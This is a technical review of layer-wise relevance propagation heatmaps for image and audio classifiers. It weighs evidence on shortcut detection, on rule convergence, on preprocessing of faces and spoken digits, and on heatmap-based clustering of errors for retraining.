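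This measure is a less clean test than the watermark study because it has a weakness that Clark and colleagues don't discuss. Outlines are mostly changes from light to dark, so much of the information about shapes is in the lightness channel. A network that recognises a horse by its legs also needs that channel, and a total for the whole channel doesn't show whether the network relies on shapes or on overall brightness.

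### How far the result reaches

The choice to ignore signs matters most. Suppose ten pixels of the logo each have a relevance of 1 for "dog". Together they contribute 10 to the score. If five instead have 1 and five have −1, they contribute 0, but the sum of their absolute values is still 10. A network that had learned the shortcut should have relevance of mostly one sign on the logo, while in a balanced network positive and negative relevance might largely cancel. Clark and colleagues used absolute values to measure importance in general rather than for one class. Someone could use their published code to repeat the analysis with signed sums and test whether LRP separates the networks better than it does in their figures.

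They also used the default settings, with α = 2 and β = 1 for the alpha-beta rule, and didn't try combining different rules at different depths, as practitioners now do. They argue, reasonably, that tuning the settings until the heatmap shows a known artifact doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the artifact is. But a combination chosen in advance, for reasons unrelated to the watermark, would have been a fair test.

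Networks trained without watermarks had high ratios, and some relevance on the logo is justified because it did disturb them. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half had the logo. But that doesn't justify such high ratios, since the confounded networks lost far more on balanced data and still had lower ones.

Clark and colleagues present their study as a check on the claim that LRP exposed the copyright tag in the horse photographs. But that claim also rested on tests in which removing the tag from pictures or pasting it in changed the score as the heatmaps suggested. The tag was also equally visible to both classifiers, yet only one had most of its relevance on the tag. Salience alone can't explain that difference, although the comparison isn't controlled, because the two classifiers needed different versions of LRP. The new results do much more to weaken claims based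 only on heatmaps, such as the claim that the deep network VGG16 also relies on the tag.

The preprint seems to have drawn no published reply by early October 2026. Other experiments with planted artifacts had similar results, though not all of them used LRP. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on an artifact. Explanations were of little use to someone who didn't know what to look for, especially if the artifact was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes highlighted artifacts that a model didn't use.

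*HullProbe* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for ship classifiers. The researchers tinted hulls red or blue to match the class, then trained models with five methods meant to reduce reliance on such clues. The effect of swapping the colours varied by 0.27 across the models, but the share of attribution on the hull varied by no more than 0.05. The three attribution methods they compared could locate the tinted hull but gave almost no indication of how much each model depended on it. LRP was not one of the three, but the result fits the watermark study well.

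By contrast, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that attribution to a planted patch rose as the patch became more common in the training data. Its method uses the training images as well as the trained model, which may be why it detected the change.

### Do the later layers affect the heatmap?

The last layers of a network decide between the classes, so a heatmap that hardly depends on them can't explain the decision. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that several common LRP rules produce such heatmaps.

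The argument is easiest to follow for the alpha-beta rule with β = 0, under which each neuron passes down only positive shares that add up to 1. In a network with two neurons in every layer, for example, each neuron might pass two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts at the left neuron, the split between left and right is 0.67 to 0.33 after one layer, 0.52 to 0.48 after three and 0.502 to 0.498 after five. Starting at the right neuron reverses these numbers, so after five layers the split hardly depends on where the relevance started.

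With negative shares the opposite can happen. Suppose each neuron passes 2 times its relevance down to its own side and −1 times to the other. A relevance of 1 that starts on the left becomes 2 on the left and −1 on the right, then 5 and −4. The total is always 1, but the difference between the sides triples at every layer. Negative relevance therefore preserves the distinction between classes, and the growing values may also explain why such heatmaps are noisy.

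Sixt and colleagues prove the general version. Each layer's shares form a matrix with no negative entries, and the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, except in some special cases. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the later layers can change the heatmap's overall strength but not its pattern.

They tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one experiment, they computed heatmaps for the correct class and for a random class and compared them using SSIM, an index of image similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. SSIM was very close to 1 for these rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for other methods. On one photograph, the rule with β = 0 produced almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

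In another test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and the heatmaps again barely changed. They took this sanity check from a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and others.

They also skipped the last layers and sent random relevance backwards from a chosen layer. Different random starts produced nearly the same pattern, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for almost every modified rule. The exceptions were the basic rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative contributions mix. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, though the proof doesn't cover it because its matrices have negative entries.

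Using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule below them helped only partly. On VGG-16, random weights changed the heatmaps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50 the convergence remained. That network has only one fully connected layer, and an averaging layer sends the same relevance to every position in the picture.

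### The case against the randomisation check

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), most of whom also co-wrote the first paper on LRP, object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change under random weights. They started from conflicting results in two tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Plain gradients did better than LRP when the weights were randomised, but LRP did clearly better in a perturbation test with blurred patches.

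Noisy heatmaps do well in the randomisation check. SSIM depends on how two heatmaps vary together, and two unrelated patterns of noise don't, so their similarity is close to zero. A method that produced random dots would therefore get a near-perfect score. This gives the noisy gradients of deep networks an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the model.

They also argue that a good heatmap should keep part of its pattern when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the untouched lower layers don't react to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the lake relevant. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the lake stayed irrelevant, and the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible in the heatmaps.

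Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomised. If two groups of neurons are the same size and one has activations at least ten times those of the other, a theorem puts the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive sum at no more than about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past its weights, randomising one layer may not change the output much. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomisation were strongly correlated, so a heatmap that stayed the same was correct.

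Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model should change its explanations. They would use the check only to find out whether the explanations change at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

This is a convincing reply to the randomisation check, but it doesn't answer most of the rest of the case by Sixt and colleagues. Comparing two classes requires no random weights, and noise can't explain why the heatmaps for a cat and a dog look the same. LRP's good results with blurred patches don't show that its heatmaps distinguish between classes, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a heatmap that marks this object for every class will still find the patches that matter. The positive-only rules are therefore a poor choice for anyone who needs to know why a network preferred one class to another.

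The dispute also matters for the watermark study, which used α = 2 and β = 1, one of the settings that converged. If the later layers have little effect on such heatmaps, they will mostly reflect the structure of the picture. But the epsilon rule with a small ε stays close to gradient times input, which doesn't converge, and it separated confounded from balanced networks no better. Convergence can therefore explain at most part of what Clark and colleagues found.

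### When a heatmap is enough

A heatmap shows only how a given rule divided the score for one picture among its pixels. That is enough to choose which part of the picture to edit next, and a surprising patch of relevance is a good reason to look at the training data. The heatmap alone doesn't establish that the network learned to use an artifact as a clue, or how much the network's accuracy depends on that artifact.

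A lack of relevance is even weaker evidence of whether a network uses a feature. In the reversed-colour experiment, the epsilon rule gave the logo less relevance than the same area of a clean photograph, although the network was relying on the logo. Clusters of heatmaps, such as those from SpRAy, should also be interpreted with caution, because a conspicuous logo could produce its own cluster even if the network doesn't use it as a clue.

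Testing whether a network relies on an artifact requires edited pictures, like those used to test the copyright tag. The test also needs a control, because the logo disturbed even the networks trained without watermarks, just by being unfamiliar. Adding an equally visible mark that was never associated with any class would measure how much of the effect comes from unfamiliarity. If the artifact is a shortcut, it should push scores towards one particular class, and more strongly than the control does.

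Measuring how much the shortcut hurts performance requires test photographs in which the artifact is equally common in every class. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 came from such a test, which needed no heatmap. But Clark and colleagues knew what to balance because they had planted the logo themselves. Someone with an unfamiliar collection has to find the artifact first, and a heatmap can still help if the artifact is visible.

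## Preparing the input for faces and spoken digits

A network had learned to treat plain strips in photographs as evidence of an aeroplane. The strips came from a routine choice about how to make the photographs square. Researchers make many such choices before training, often by convention or by comparing accuracies. The Berlin group examined such choices in two studies, one using photographs of faces and the other using recordings of spoken digits. In each, they trained networks on the same data prepared in different ways and used heatmaps to compare what the networks relied on.

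### Two ways of straightening a face

In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) trained networks on Adience, which contains 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people. The photographs vary widely in pose, lighting and quality. Each is labelled with the person's sex and one of eight age groups, from 0–2 to over 60.

Adience comes in two versions. Rotation alignment only turns each picture until the face is roughly level. In-plane alignment also stretches and shifts the picture so that the facial features land near fixed positions. This ought to make the task easier by reducing differences unrelated to age or sex, but the fixed positions suit adults, and the stretching distorts young children's heads. Some children in the youngest group were classified correctly after rotation alignment but moved up at least one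 age group after in-plane alignment. GoogleNet, one of the networks, placed one of these children in the 8–13 age group.

The researchers compared four networks. AdienceNet has three convolutional layers, and CaffeNet is similar but has five. GoogleNet runs filters of several sizes side by side, and VGG-16 stacks 13 convolutional layers with small filters. Some networks started from random weights, and others were pretrained, meaning they started from weights learned on another dataset such as ImageNet. Because VGG-16 takes so long to train, the researchers used only pretrained versions of it. One was pretrained on ImageNet, and the other had learned to estimate age on IMDB-WIKI, a collection of 523,051 faces.

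The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Networks trained on both versions of the pictures were tested on the rotated ones.

| Network | Starting weights | Age, in-plane | Age, rotation | Age, both | Sex, in-plane | Sex, rotation | Sex, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdienceNet | Random | 51.4 | 51.9 | 53.6 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| CaffeNet | Random | 52.1 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
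| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 51.6 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 89.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| GoogleNet | Random | 54.3 | 53.3 | 56.2 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| GoogleNet | ImageNet | 56.2 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 53.6 | – | 56.5 | 92.0 | – | 92.6 |
| VGG-16 | IMDB-WIKI | 59.7 | – | 62.8 | 90.5 | – | 92.2 |

These figures date from 2017 and are of little use for judging current face classifiers, but the differences between preparations are still of interest. Rotation did better than in-plane alignment in nine of ten direct comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. The paper gives averages over five test splits without their spread. *Local Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017) quotes an earlier network's age accuracy on Adience as 50.7% ± 5.1, so a difference of half a point may be due to chance. The accuracies alone suggest that the choice of alignment hardly matters.

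Training on both versions raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points for age and by at most 1 point for sex, compared with rotation alone. It also doubled the number of training pictures without adding new people. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the greater variety matters more than the number, but they didn't test this. One possible test would be to add a second set of slightly different rotated pictures.

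### Testing on the other alignment

Alignment matters much more when the test pictures come from the other version. In this table, the figure in brackets is the loss compared with testing the network on its own alignment.

| Network | Starting weights | Trained on | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | Random | In-plane | 40.3 (−11.8) | 80.5 (−6.9) |
| CaffeNet | Random | Rotation | 46.1 (−6.2) | 84.6 (−3.2) |
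| CaffeNet | ImageNet | In-plane | 45.2 (−6.4) | 84.5 (−5.4) |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | Rotation | 48.8 (−3.3) | 88.5 (−2.1) |
| GoogleNet | Random | In-plane | 44.6 (−9.7) | 83.5 (−4.4) |
| GoogleNet | Random | Rotation | 46.4 (−6.9) | 86.0 (−2.9) |
| GoogleNet | ImageNet | In-plane | 49.4 (−6.8) | 89.6 (−1.4) |
| GoogleNet | ImageNet | Rotation | 53.6 (−3.8) | 90.0 (−1.6) |

CaffeNet and GoogleNet, when started from random weights and trained on in-plane faces, did worse at predicting age than a 2014 classifier without a deep network, which reached 45.1%. Training on rotated faces nearly always led to smaller losses, probably because those pictures keep the natural proportions of the face and vary more. Networks trained on both versions did well on either, with a difference of less than one point.

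In the swapped tests, starting from ImageNet weights reduced the loss in all eight comparisons, by between about a fifth and two thirds, but never removed it. This supports a weaker claim than the one Lapuschkin and colleagues make, which is that suitable starting weights largely make up for the artifacts of alignment.

They also claim that pretrained networks that had learned from rotated faces did as well on the wrong alignment as networks with random starting weights did on the right one. This is true of GoogleNet on both tasks and of CaffeNet on sex, but on age the pretrained CaffeNet reached only 48.8%, against 52.3% with random starting weights. ImageNet weights hadn't helped CaffeNet with age in the ordinary test either. The researchers suggest that its ImageNet weights were worse to start with. On ImageNet itself, CaffeNet's five best guesses missed the correct class for 19.6% of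 the photographs, compared with 6.6% for GoogleNet.

The choice of alignment still mattered with pretraining. The largest advantage of rotation in the first table, 1.2 points, was for a pretrained network. Pretraining can raise accuracy by more than a poor alignment lowers it, but the poor alignment still gives children's heads the wrong shape.

The best starting weights also depend on the task. *How Transferable are CNN-based Features for Age and Gender Classification?* (2016) found that a network pretrained on faces beat one pretrained on general photographs for both age and sex. With VGG-16, however, face pretraining was about six points better for age but slightly worse for sex, possibly because the network had learned to estimate age from IMDB-WIKI, which may not help much to tell men from women.

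### What the face heatmaps added

The heatmaps suggested why pretraining helps, which accuracy alone doesn't show. When GoogleNet started from random weights, the relevance for its predictions of sex fell on a few separate features, such as eyebrows and lips for women, and the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. With ImageNet weights, the relevance covered larger parts of the face. A network that combines many features should lose less accuracy when the alignment distorts some of them, and the pretrained GoogleNet did.

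This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. GoogleNet's sex classification is the only case with both swapped tests and heatmaps for different starting weights. The heatmaps for age compare two versions of VGG-16, which has no swapped tests. Relevance was mostly on facial features in the version pretrained on faces, while the ImageNet version had more on clothing and the background. This fits the six-point gap in age accuracy, but nobody blurred the clothing to see whether the predictions changed.

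The researchers used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that the later layers have little effect on the fine detail of similar heatmaps, so the broad regions are better evidence than the detail. In all three networks whose heatmaps the paper shows, these regions were the hairline and eyes for women and the lower half of the face for men. *Local Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* found that only the eyes were important for classifying sex, which agrees with the heatmaps for women but not for men.

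The decision to train on both alignments came from comparing accuracies, not from the heatmaps. It brought VGG-16's accuracy at classifying sex to 92.6%, above the previous best published result of 91.0%, from a commercial system. The stretched heads are visible in the pictures without heatmaps.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) identify shirt collars as an artifact in the Adience collection, one that neither alignment removes. They addressed it in a network that predicts sex by applying Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that model a known artifact and make a network stop relying on it. The version they used filters the artifact out of the network's activations without retraining, and they report that it made the predictions more robust.

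Collars are harder to test than the copyright tag on the horse photographs because they look different in every picture, so pasting the same one everywhere would not represent them well. Anders and colleagues propose instead adding the artifact's pattern of activations inside the network. They acknowledge that this test is valid only if the pattern represents the artifact.

### Spoken digits as pictures and as waveforms

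The face study compared two versions of a picture. With sound, researchers can give the network either a picture of the sound or the recording itself. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues compared the two in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (2018), using AudioMNIST, a dataset they recorded themselves. Sixty people, 12 of them women, said each digit from 0 to 9 in English 50 times, which gave 30,000 recordings with a total length of about nine and a half hours.

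The researchers reduced each recording to 8,000 samples per second, where each sample is the signal's level at one instant. They placed the recording at a random position in a one-second clip and filled the rest with zeros. One network, AudioNet, received these 8,000 numbers directly.

The other network, a version of the image classifier AlexNet, received a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Each point shows how strong a frequency is at that moment. The researchers made the spectrogram by cutting the clip into overlapping segments of 455 samples and measuring the strength of each frequency in each segment. The picture had 227 by 227 points.

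No speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. For the task of recognising a speaker's sex, the researchers used the 12 women and 12 randomly chosen men.

AlexNet recognised 95.82% of the digits and the speaker's sex in 95.87% of the recordings, while AudioNet reached 92.53% and 91.74%. These results are also historical. Becker and colleagues caution against comparing the networks closely because their training differed. AudioNet's accuracy on sex also varied widely between test splits, largely because it consistently misclassified one speaker. Judged by accuracy alone, the spectrogram would be the better input by three or four points, but accuracy doesn't show which features of a recording either network uses.

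When AlexNet classified a speaker's sex, its heatmaps had most of their relevance at low frequencies. This suggested that the network used the fundamental frequency, which we hear as the pitch of a voice, and the first few harmonics, which are multiples of it. When AlexNet classified the same spectrogram by digit, the relevance was in other parts of it. The relevance also differed from digit to digit, but the researchers couldn't match it to particular speech sounds.

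To test the idea about pitch, the researchers stretched or compressed the frequency axis of the test spectrograms so that men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. AlexNet's accuracy in identifying the speaker's sex fell to 20.3%. This is strong evidence, because merely damaging the spectrograms should push accuracy towards 50%. The test confirms that the network relies on where the frequencies lie, but not that it relies on pitch in particular, because rescaling the axis also moves the resonances of the throat and mouth, which differ between men and women too.

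AudioNet's heatmaps were much less informative. Relevance was mainly on samples far from zero, and the padding had none. Little can be learned about the network from either result, because most propagation rules assign no relevance to an input of zero.

A perturbation test showed that the heatmaps still contained useful information. The researchers set 1% of the samples in each signal to zero and measured how well AudioNet recognised the digits. Accuracy fell from 92.53% to 92% when they chose the samples at random, to 85% when they chose those with the largest amplitude and to 77% when they chose the most relevant ones. Relevance was therefore a better guide than amplitude to which samples mattered to the network.

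Accuracy in classifying the speaker's sex began to fall only after 60% of the signal had been set to zero at random. Becker and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely on the envelope, the overall rise and fall in loudness, which survives scattered gaps. But the pitch also remains recognisable, so the test doesn't show whether the networks use the envelope or the pitch.

### Why a waveform heatmap is hard to read

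A patch of relevant pixels may show an ear or a watermark, but a run of relevant sound samples shows only a stretch of waveform. Pitch depends on how often a pattern repeats, and this information is spread over the whole signal. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that identifies the frequency of a pure tone, where it makes no difference which peaks and troughs the network uses.

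Their solution is to move the relevance from the samples to the frequencies. The Fourier transform splits any signal into waves of different frequencies, and its inverse adds the waves up again. Because this addition is a weighted sum, LRP can treat it as one more layer placed before the trained network. If x_n is sample n, R_n is its relevance and c_kn is the amount that the wave of frequency k adds to that sample, the basic rule gives the wave a relevance of:

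R_k = Σ_n (c_kn / x_n) R_n

Suppose a signal has four samples, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. It is the sum of a constant level of 1 and a wave that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. A simple classifier adds the first and third samples and subtracts the other two, so the score is 2. The basic rule gives the samples relevances of 1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −0.5, which suggests that the second and fourth samples count against the class. If the relevance is moved to the frequencies, the constant level gets 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 and the wave gets 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which shows that the classifier responds only to the alternation.

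The method needs no retraining and conserves relevance, apart from the effect of a small ε. Applying it to short windows of the signal produces a heatmap over a spectrogram, even if the network has never received a spectrogram as input. But shorter windows blur the frequencies. In a test on artificial signals with known answers, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies when the transform covered the whole signal, but only 36% did with windows a tenth as long.

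### Comparing the two kinds of network

Vielhaben and colleagues used the method to compare two networks of the same design that recognised a speaker's sex from AudioMNIST recordings. The network that received waveforms was right 92% of the time, and the one that received the strength of each frequency over the whole recording was right 98% of the time. The table shows the frequencies whose average relevance was in the top tenth.

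| Speakers | Typical pitch | Waveform network | Frequency network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 85–155 Hz | 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz | 83–160 Hz and a few between 293 and 436 Hz |
| Women | 165–255 Hz | 182–255 and 392–487 Hz | 157–253 and 18–20 Hz |

The waveform network used pitch and harmonics, while the frequency network used mostly pitch. This makes it less likely that the waveform network recognised a speaker's sex from the envelope alone.

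The frequency network's heatmap for women also showed relevance at 18–20 Hz. No voice is that low, so Vielhaben and colleagues attribute it to noise. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick this network, but the heatmap is a reason to filter out the lowest frequencies and test it again, which Vielhaben and colleagues don't report doing.

They planted a similar fault by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the training recordings of "zero" and to no other digit. The waveform network had an accuracy of about 94%, the same as a network trained on clean recordings, but it classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the speaker had said. In their example, the frequency heatmap had its relevance below 50 Hz, where the noise was. They claim that only frequency heatmaps can reveal such a fault. This is a little too strong, because the waveform heatmap also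 had suspicious relevance in the silence before and after the word, though it didn't show what the network had detected there.

The method raised a similar suspicion about a network that classifies heartbeats in electrocardiograms into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For 44.3% of the test heartbeats, the largest relevance was at frequency zero, which represents the signal's average level. Cardiologists look at the shape of the beat instead, so Vielhaben and colleagues call the network a Clever Hans predictor. That conclusion is premature, because a signal whose values are far from zero has a large average, and frequency zero can then easily receive a lot of relevance. Shifting the test signals up or down would show whether the level affects the predictions. If it does, subtracting the average from each signal before training would be an easy fix.

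### Choosing an input for sound

Neither audio study changed its preprocessing in response to a heatmap and then measured whether the change helped. Vielhaben and colleagues propose using heatmaps along with accuracy to choose between waveforms and spectrograms, but which to use is still an open question. According to *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems* (2026), the performance of networks that use raw audio is not fully understood and varies by task.

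Choosing recordings carefully can make spectrogram heatmaps easier to interpret. *How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress* (2025) applies LRP to words such as "subject", "address" and "refuse", which speakers may stress on either syllable. Comparing heatmaps for two pronunciations of the same word avoids many of the differences that made the digit heatmaps hard to interpret.

Another option is to make the heatmap audible. *AudioMNIST* (Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the digit study, proposes this because listeners may find an explanation of sound easier to understand as sound. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) points out that most explanations of audio networks still cover only the input. They can mark an important part of a spectrogram, but they don't show what the network's neurons have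 learned to detect there.

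## Clustering a network's errors to choose new training images

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) uses LRP to group the images that a network gets wrong, then picks new training images that resemble them. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) developed it with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for cars, and described it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. They changed the training data based on heatmaps and then measured the result, which nobody did in the studies of faces and speech. Car safety standards require manufacturers to identify the situations in which a system might fail, so a list of distinct kinds of error is useful to them even without retraining.

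### From errors to clusters

HUDD starts with a labelled test set and keeps only the images that the network gets wrong. If the network outputs numbers instead of classes, someone has to set a threshold for what counts as wrong. For a network that locates 27 points on a face, an image counted as an error if the predicted points were, on average, more than four pixels from their correct positions.

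LRP computes the relevance of every neuron in every layer on its way down to the pixels, and HUDD keeps the resulting heatmaps for the internal layers. A heatmap for the eighth layer of the image network AlexNet has 169 positions for each of 256 filters, or 43,264 numbers. Fahmy and colleagues prefer internal layers because they leave out details such as the background.

HUDD rescales the values in each layer to between 0 and 1. To compare two heatmaps, it squares the difference at each neuron, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If a layer had three neurons, the heatmaps (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) would be √(0 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 apart.

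The clustering algorithm first treats every image as its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. HUDD does this for each layer and scores the result by:

WICD = (1/K) Σ_j ICD_j × |C_j| / |C|

Here K is the number of clusters, ICD_j is the average distance between two images in cluster j, |C_j| is the size of that cluster, and |C| is the number of errors. HUDD sets K to the value beyond which adding clusters barely lowers this score, then uses the layer with the lowest score.

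The division by K is odd, because the weights |C_j| / |C| already add up to 1. If the average distance is 1 in every cluster, 10 clusters score 0.1 and 20 score 0.05, so a layer with more clusters gets a better score even if its clusters are no tighter. Layers with few neurons also have an advantage, because the distance sums differences over all neurons.

The propagation rule may also matter. Fahmy and colleagues' example rule counts only positive weights, like the alpha-beta rule with β = 0. Sixt and colleagues found that a network's later layers hardly affect heatmaps made with such rules, at least in layers far from the output. The clusters may therefore depend more on what a picture contains than on why the network chose the wrong class, but Fahmy and colleagues didn't test this.

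### From clusters to new images

An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they have in common. One of IEE's networks classifies a driver's gaze into eight directions. In some of its clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In another, the eye was looking straight ahead, and the network had no class for that.

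More training images can help with borderline gazes, but the missing direction requires a new class. Engineers can also change the system around the network. *HUDD* (2022), which describes the software, suggests adding a camera at a different angle.

HUDD chooses images for retraining without using the engineer's descriptions. It assigns each image in an unlabelled pool to the cluster that contains the most similar error. Every image is closest to some cluster, even if the network classifies it correctly, so HUDD limits how many images each cluster can receive. The formula for this limit uses the size of the test set and the network's accuracy on it, but with the published settings the limit is about 30% of the cluster's size. A cluster of 100 errors gets the 30 or so closest images, and the other images assigned to it go to their next closest cluster if it still has room.

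People then label the selected images. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare errors count as much as common ones. Finally, it adds these images to the original training set and continues training from the network's existing weights.

### How many clusters had a recognisable cause

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four used simulated images to recognise gaze direction, open or closed eyes, head pose and points on the face. The other two used real photographs to recognise traffic signs and eyeglasses. HUDD found between 14 and 20 clusters for five of the networks. It found 71 for the points on the face, where it clustered the errors for each part of the face separately. Inspecting five images per cluster would cover 80 of the 5,371 gaze errors, or 355 of the 1,554 errors on face points.

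The simulators record settings such as the angle of the head, so the researchers could check some of the clusters without relying on human judgment. They chose values of these settings that were likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A cluster passed if one of the settings varied at most half as much within the cluster as across all the errors, and the setting's average in the cluster was close to one of the chosen values.

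By this standard, 13 of the 15 clusters for gaze direction had a likely cause, as did 8 of the 14 for open or closed eyes and 15 of the 17 for head pose. (Elsewhere the paper gives 16 clusters for gaze.) The total was 36 of 46, or 78%. The researchers inspected the other ten and found plausible causes for them too, such as visible white teeth, which the training images never showed.

The standard is fairly lenient because a gaze angle counted as close to a border if it was within a quarter of the class's width, and half of all angles are that close. The face points and the real photographs had no such check.

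### What retraining gained

For comparison, Fahmy and colleagues labelled the same number of images chosen at random from the pool and retrained the network on those. They repeated the experiment ten times. The last three columns give test set accuracy in percent.

| Task | Images in pool | Images labelled | Before | HUDD | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 72,500 | 1,615 | 95.95 | 96.23 | 95.80 |
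| Open or closed eyes | 4,103 | 160 | 88.03 | 94.41 | 92.33 |
| Head pose | 4,700 | 481 | 44.07 | 68.13 | 66.30 |
| Points on the face | 6,864 | 502 | 44.99 | 75.23 | 73.83 |
| Traffic signs | 9,775 | 704 | 81.65 | 93.03 | 92.73 |
| Eyeglasses | 13,194 | 258 | 84.12 | 97.04 | 96.67 |

HUDD did better than random choice on all six tasks, but by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. On five of them, most of the improvement came from adding data. Random images produced 92% to 97% of HUDD's gain on the last four tasks in the table, and about two thirds on open or closed eyes. On gaze direction, random images made the network slightly worse. The results also varied between runs. For eyeglasses and points on the face, a run with HUDD had only about a 60% chance of beating a run with random images.

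Even these differences may overstate HUDD's advantage. HUDD selected images that resembled errors in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same test set, whereas random selection did not use the test images. A fair comparison needs a second test set that is not used for selection.

HUDD required labels for 2% to 10% of each pool. Nobody labelled a whole pool and retrained on it, so it isn't clear how much accuracy was lost by labelling fewer images. Another common approach is to label the images with the least certain predictions. Fahmy and colleagues consider these methods unsuitable for such networks and didn't include one in the comparison.

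### Clustering without relevance

The comparison with random images doesn't show whether LRP was needed, because another way of finding similar pictures might have worked as well. The same group soon proposed one, called SAFE. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) lists drawbacks of HUDD. Companies often buy networks that they can't modify, which rules out LRP. Comparing large heatmaps is also slow, and in the original experiments, computing and clustering them took between 40 minutes and 14 hours. Many tiny differences at irrelevant neurons can also add up to noise.

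SAFE doesn't need access to the network. It passes the images the network got wrong through VGG-16, already trained on ImageNet, and clusters the features that VGG-16 extracts. Attaoui and colleagues report that retraining with SAFE gave better results overall than retraining with HUDD.

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 combinations of features and clustering methods on six networks for cars. They introduced known faults by altering images that the networks had classified correctly, for example by blurring or darkening them or covering a driver's mouth with a mask.

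They measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that have its most common fault, and coverage, the share of planted faults that make up at least 90% of some cluster. The table gives averages in percent for different features, all with the clustering method that generally worked best.

| Features | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
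| Xception | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Internal heatmaps, as in HUDD | 63.1 | 76.7 |
| Heatmaps of the input | 60.4 | 65.0 |
| Autoencoder | 62.9 | 54.6 |

The first four are networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the autoencoder was trained to compress and reconstruct pictures. Internal heatmaps did better than heatmaps of the input, which supports that part of HUDD's design, but they did much worse than the pretrained networks. Attaoui and colleagues think this is because blur, noise, darkness and wrong scaling affect every pixel, while a heatmap shows which pixels influenced the output. Two blurred faces can have different heatmaps if one has a shadow on the mouth and the other has a shadow on the eyes.

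The choice of faults put heatmaps at a disadvantage, because for four of the six networks every planted fault affected the whole picture. But on head pose, which also had local faults such as masks, hands and sunglasses, the internal heatmaps covered six of eight faults while VGG-16 covered all eight. The comparison also left out HUDD's original clustering algorithm, which had done poorly in a preliminary test on one network.

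Heatmaps did better on errors that arose without planted faults. For three networks, simulator settings could identify likely causes of these errors. With the same clustering method as in the table, HUDD's heatmaps produced the purest clusters of all 99 combinations, at 92% compared with 87% for VGG-16. They covered 91% of the causes, while VGG-16 covered all. Attaoui and colleagues still recommend VGG-16, because overlooking a cause is worse for safety than a few unrelated images in a cluster.

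The paper is inconsistent about HUDD's average purity on planted faults. Its detailed results give about 66% for these three networks, but a summary table gives 99%. The text matches the lower figure.

LRP doesn't seem worth the extra effort for clustering errors. Features from a pretrained network are easier to obtain, and clustering them reveals more of the causes, though the clusters are somewhat less pure on natural errors. The evidence is weaker for retraining, which the 2023 comparison didn't test. An engineer could reasonably start with pretrained features and try LRP if the clusters make no sense.

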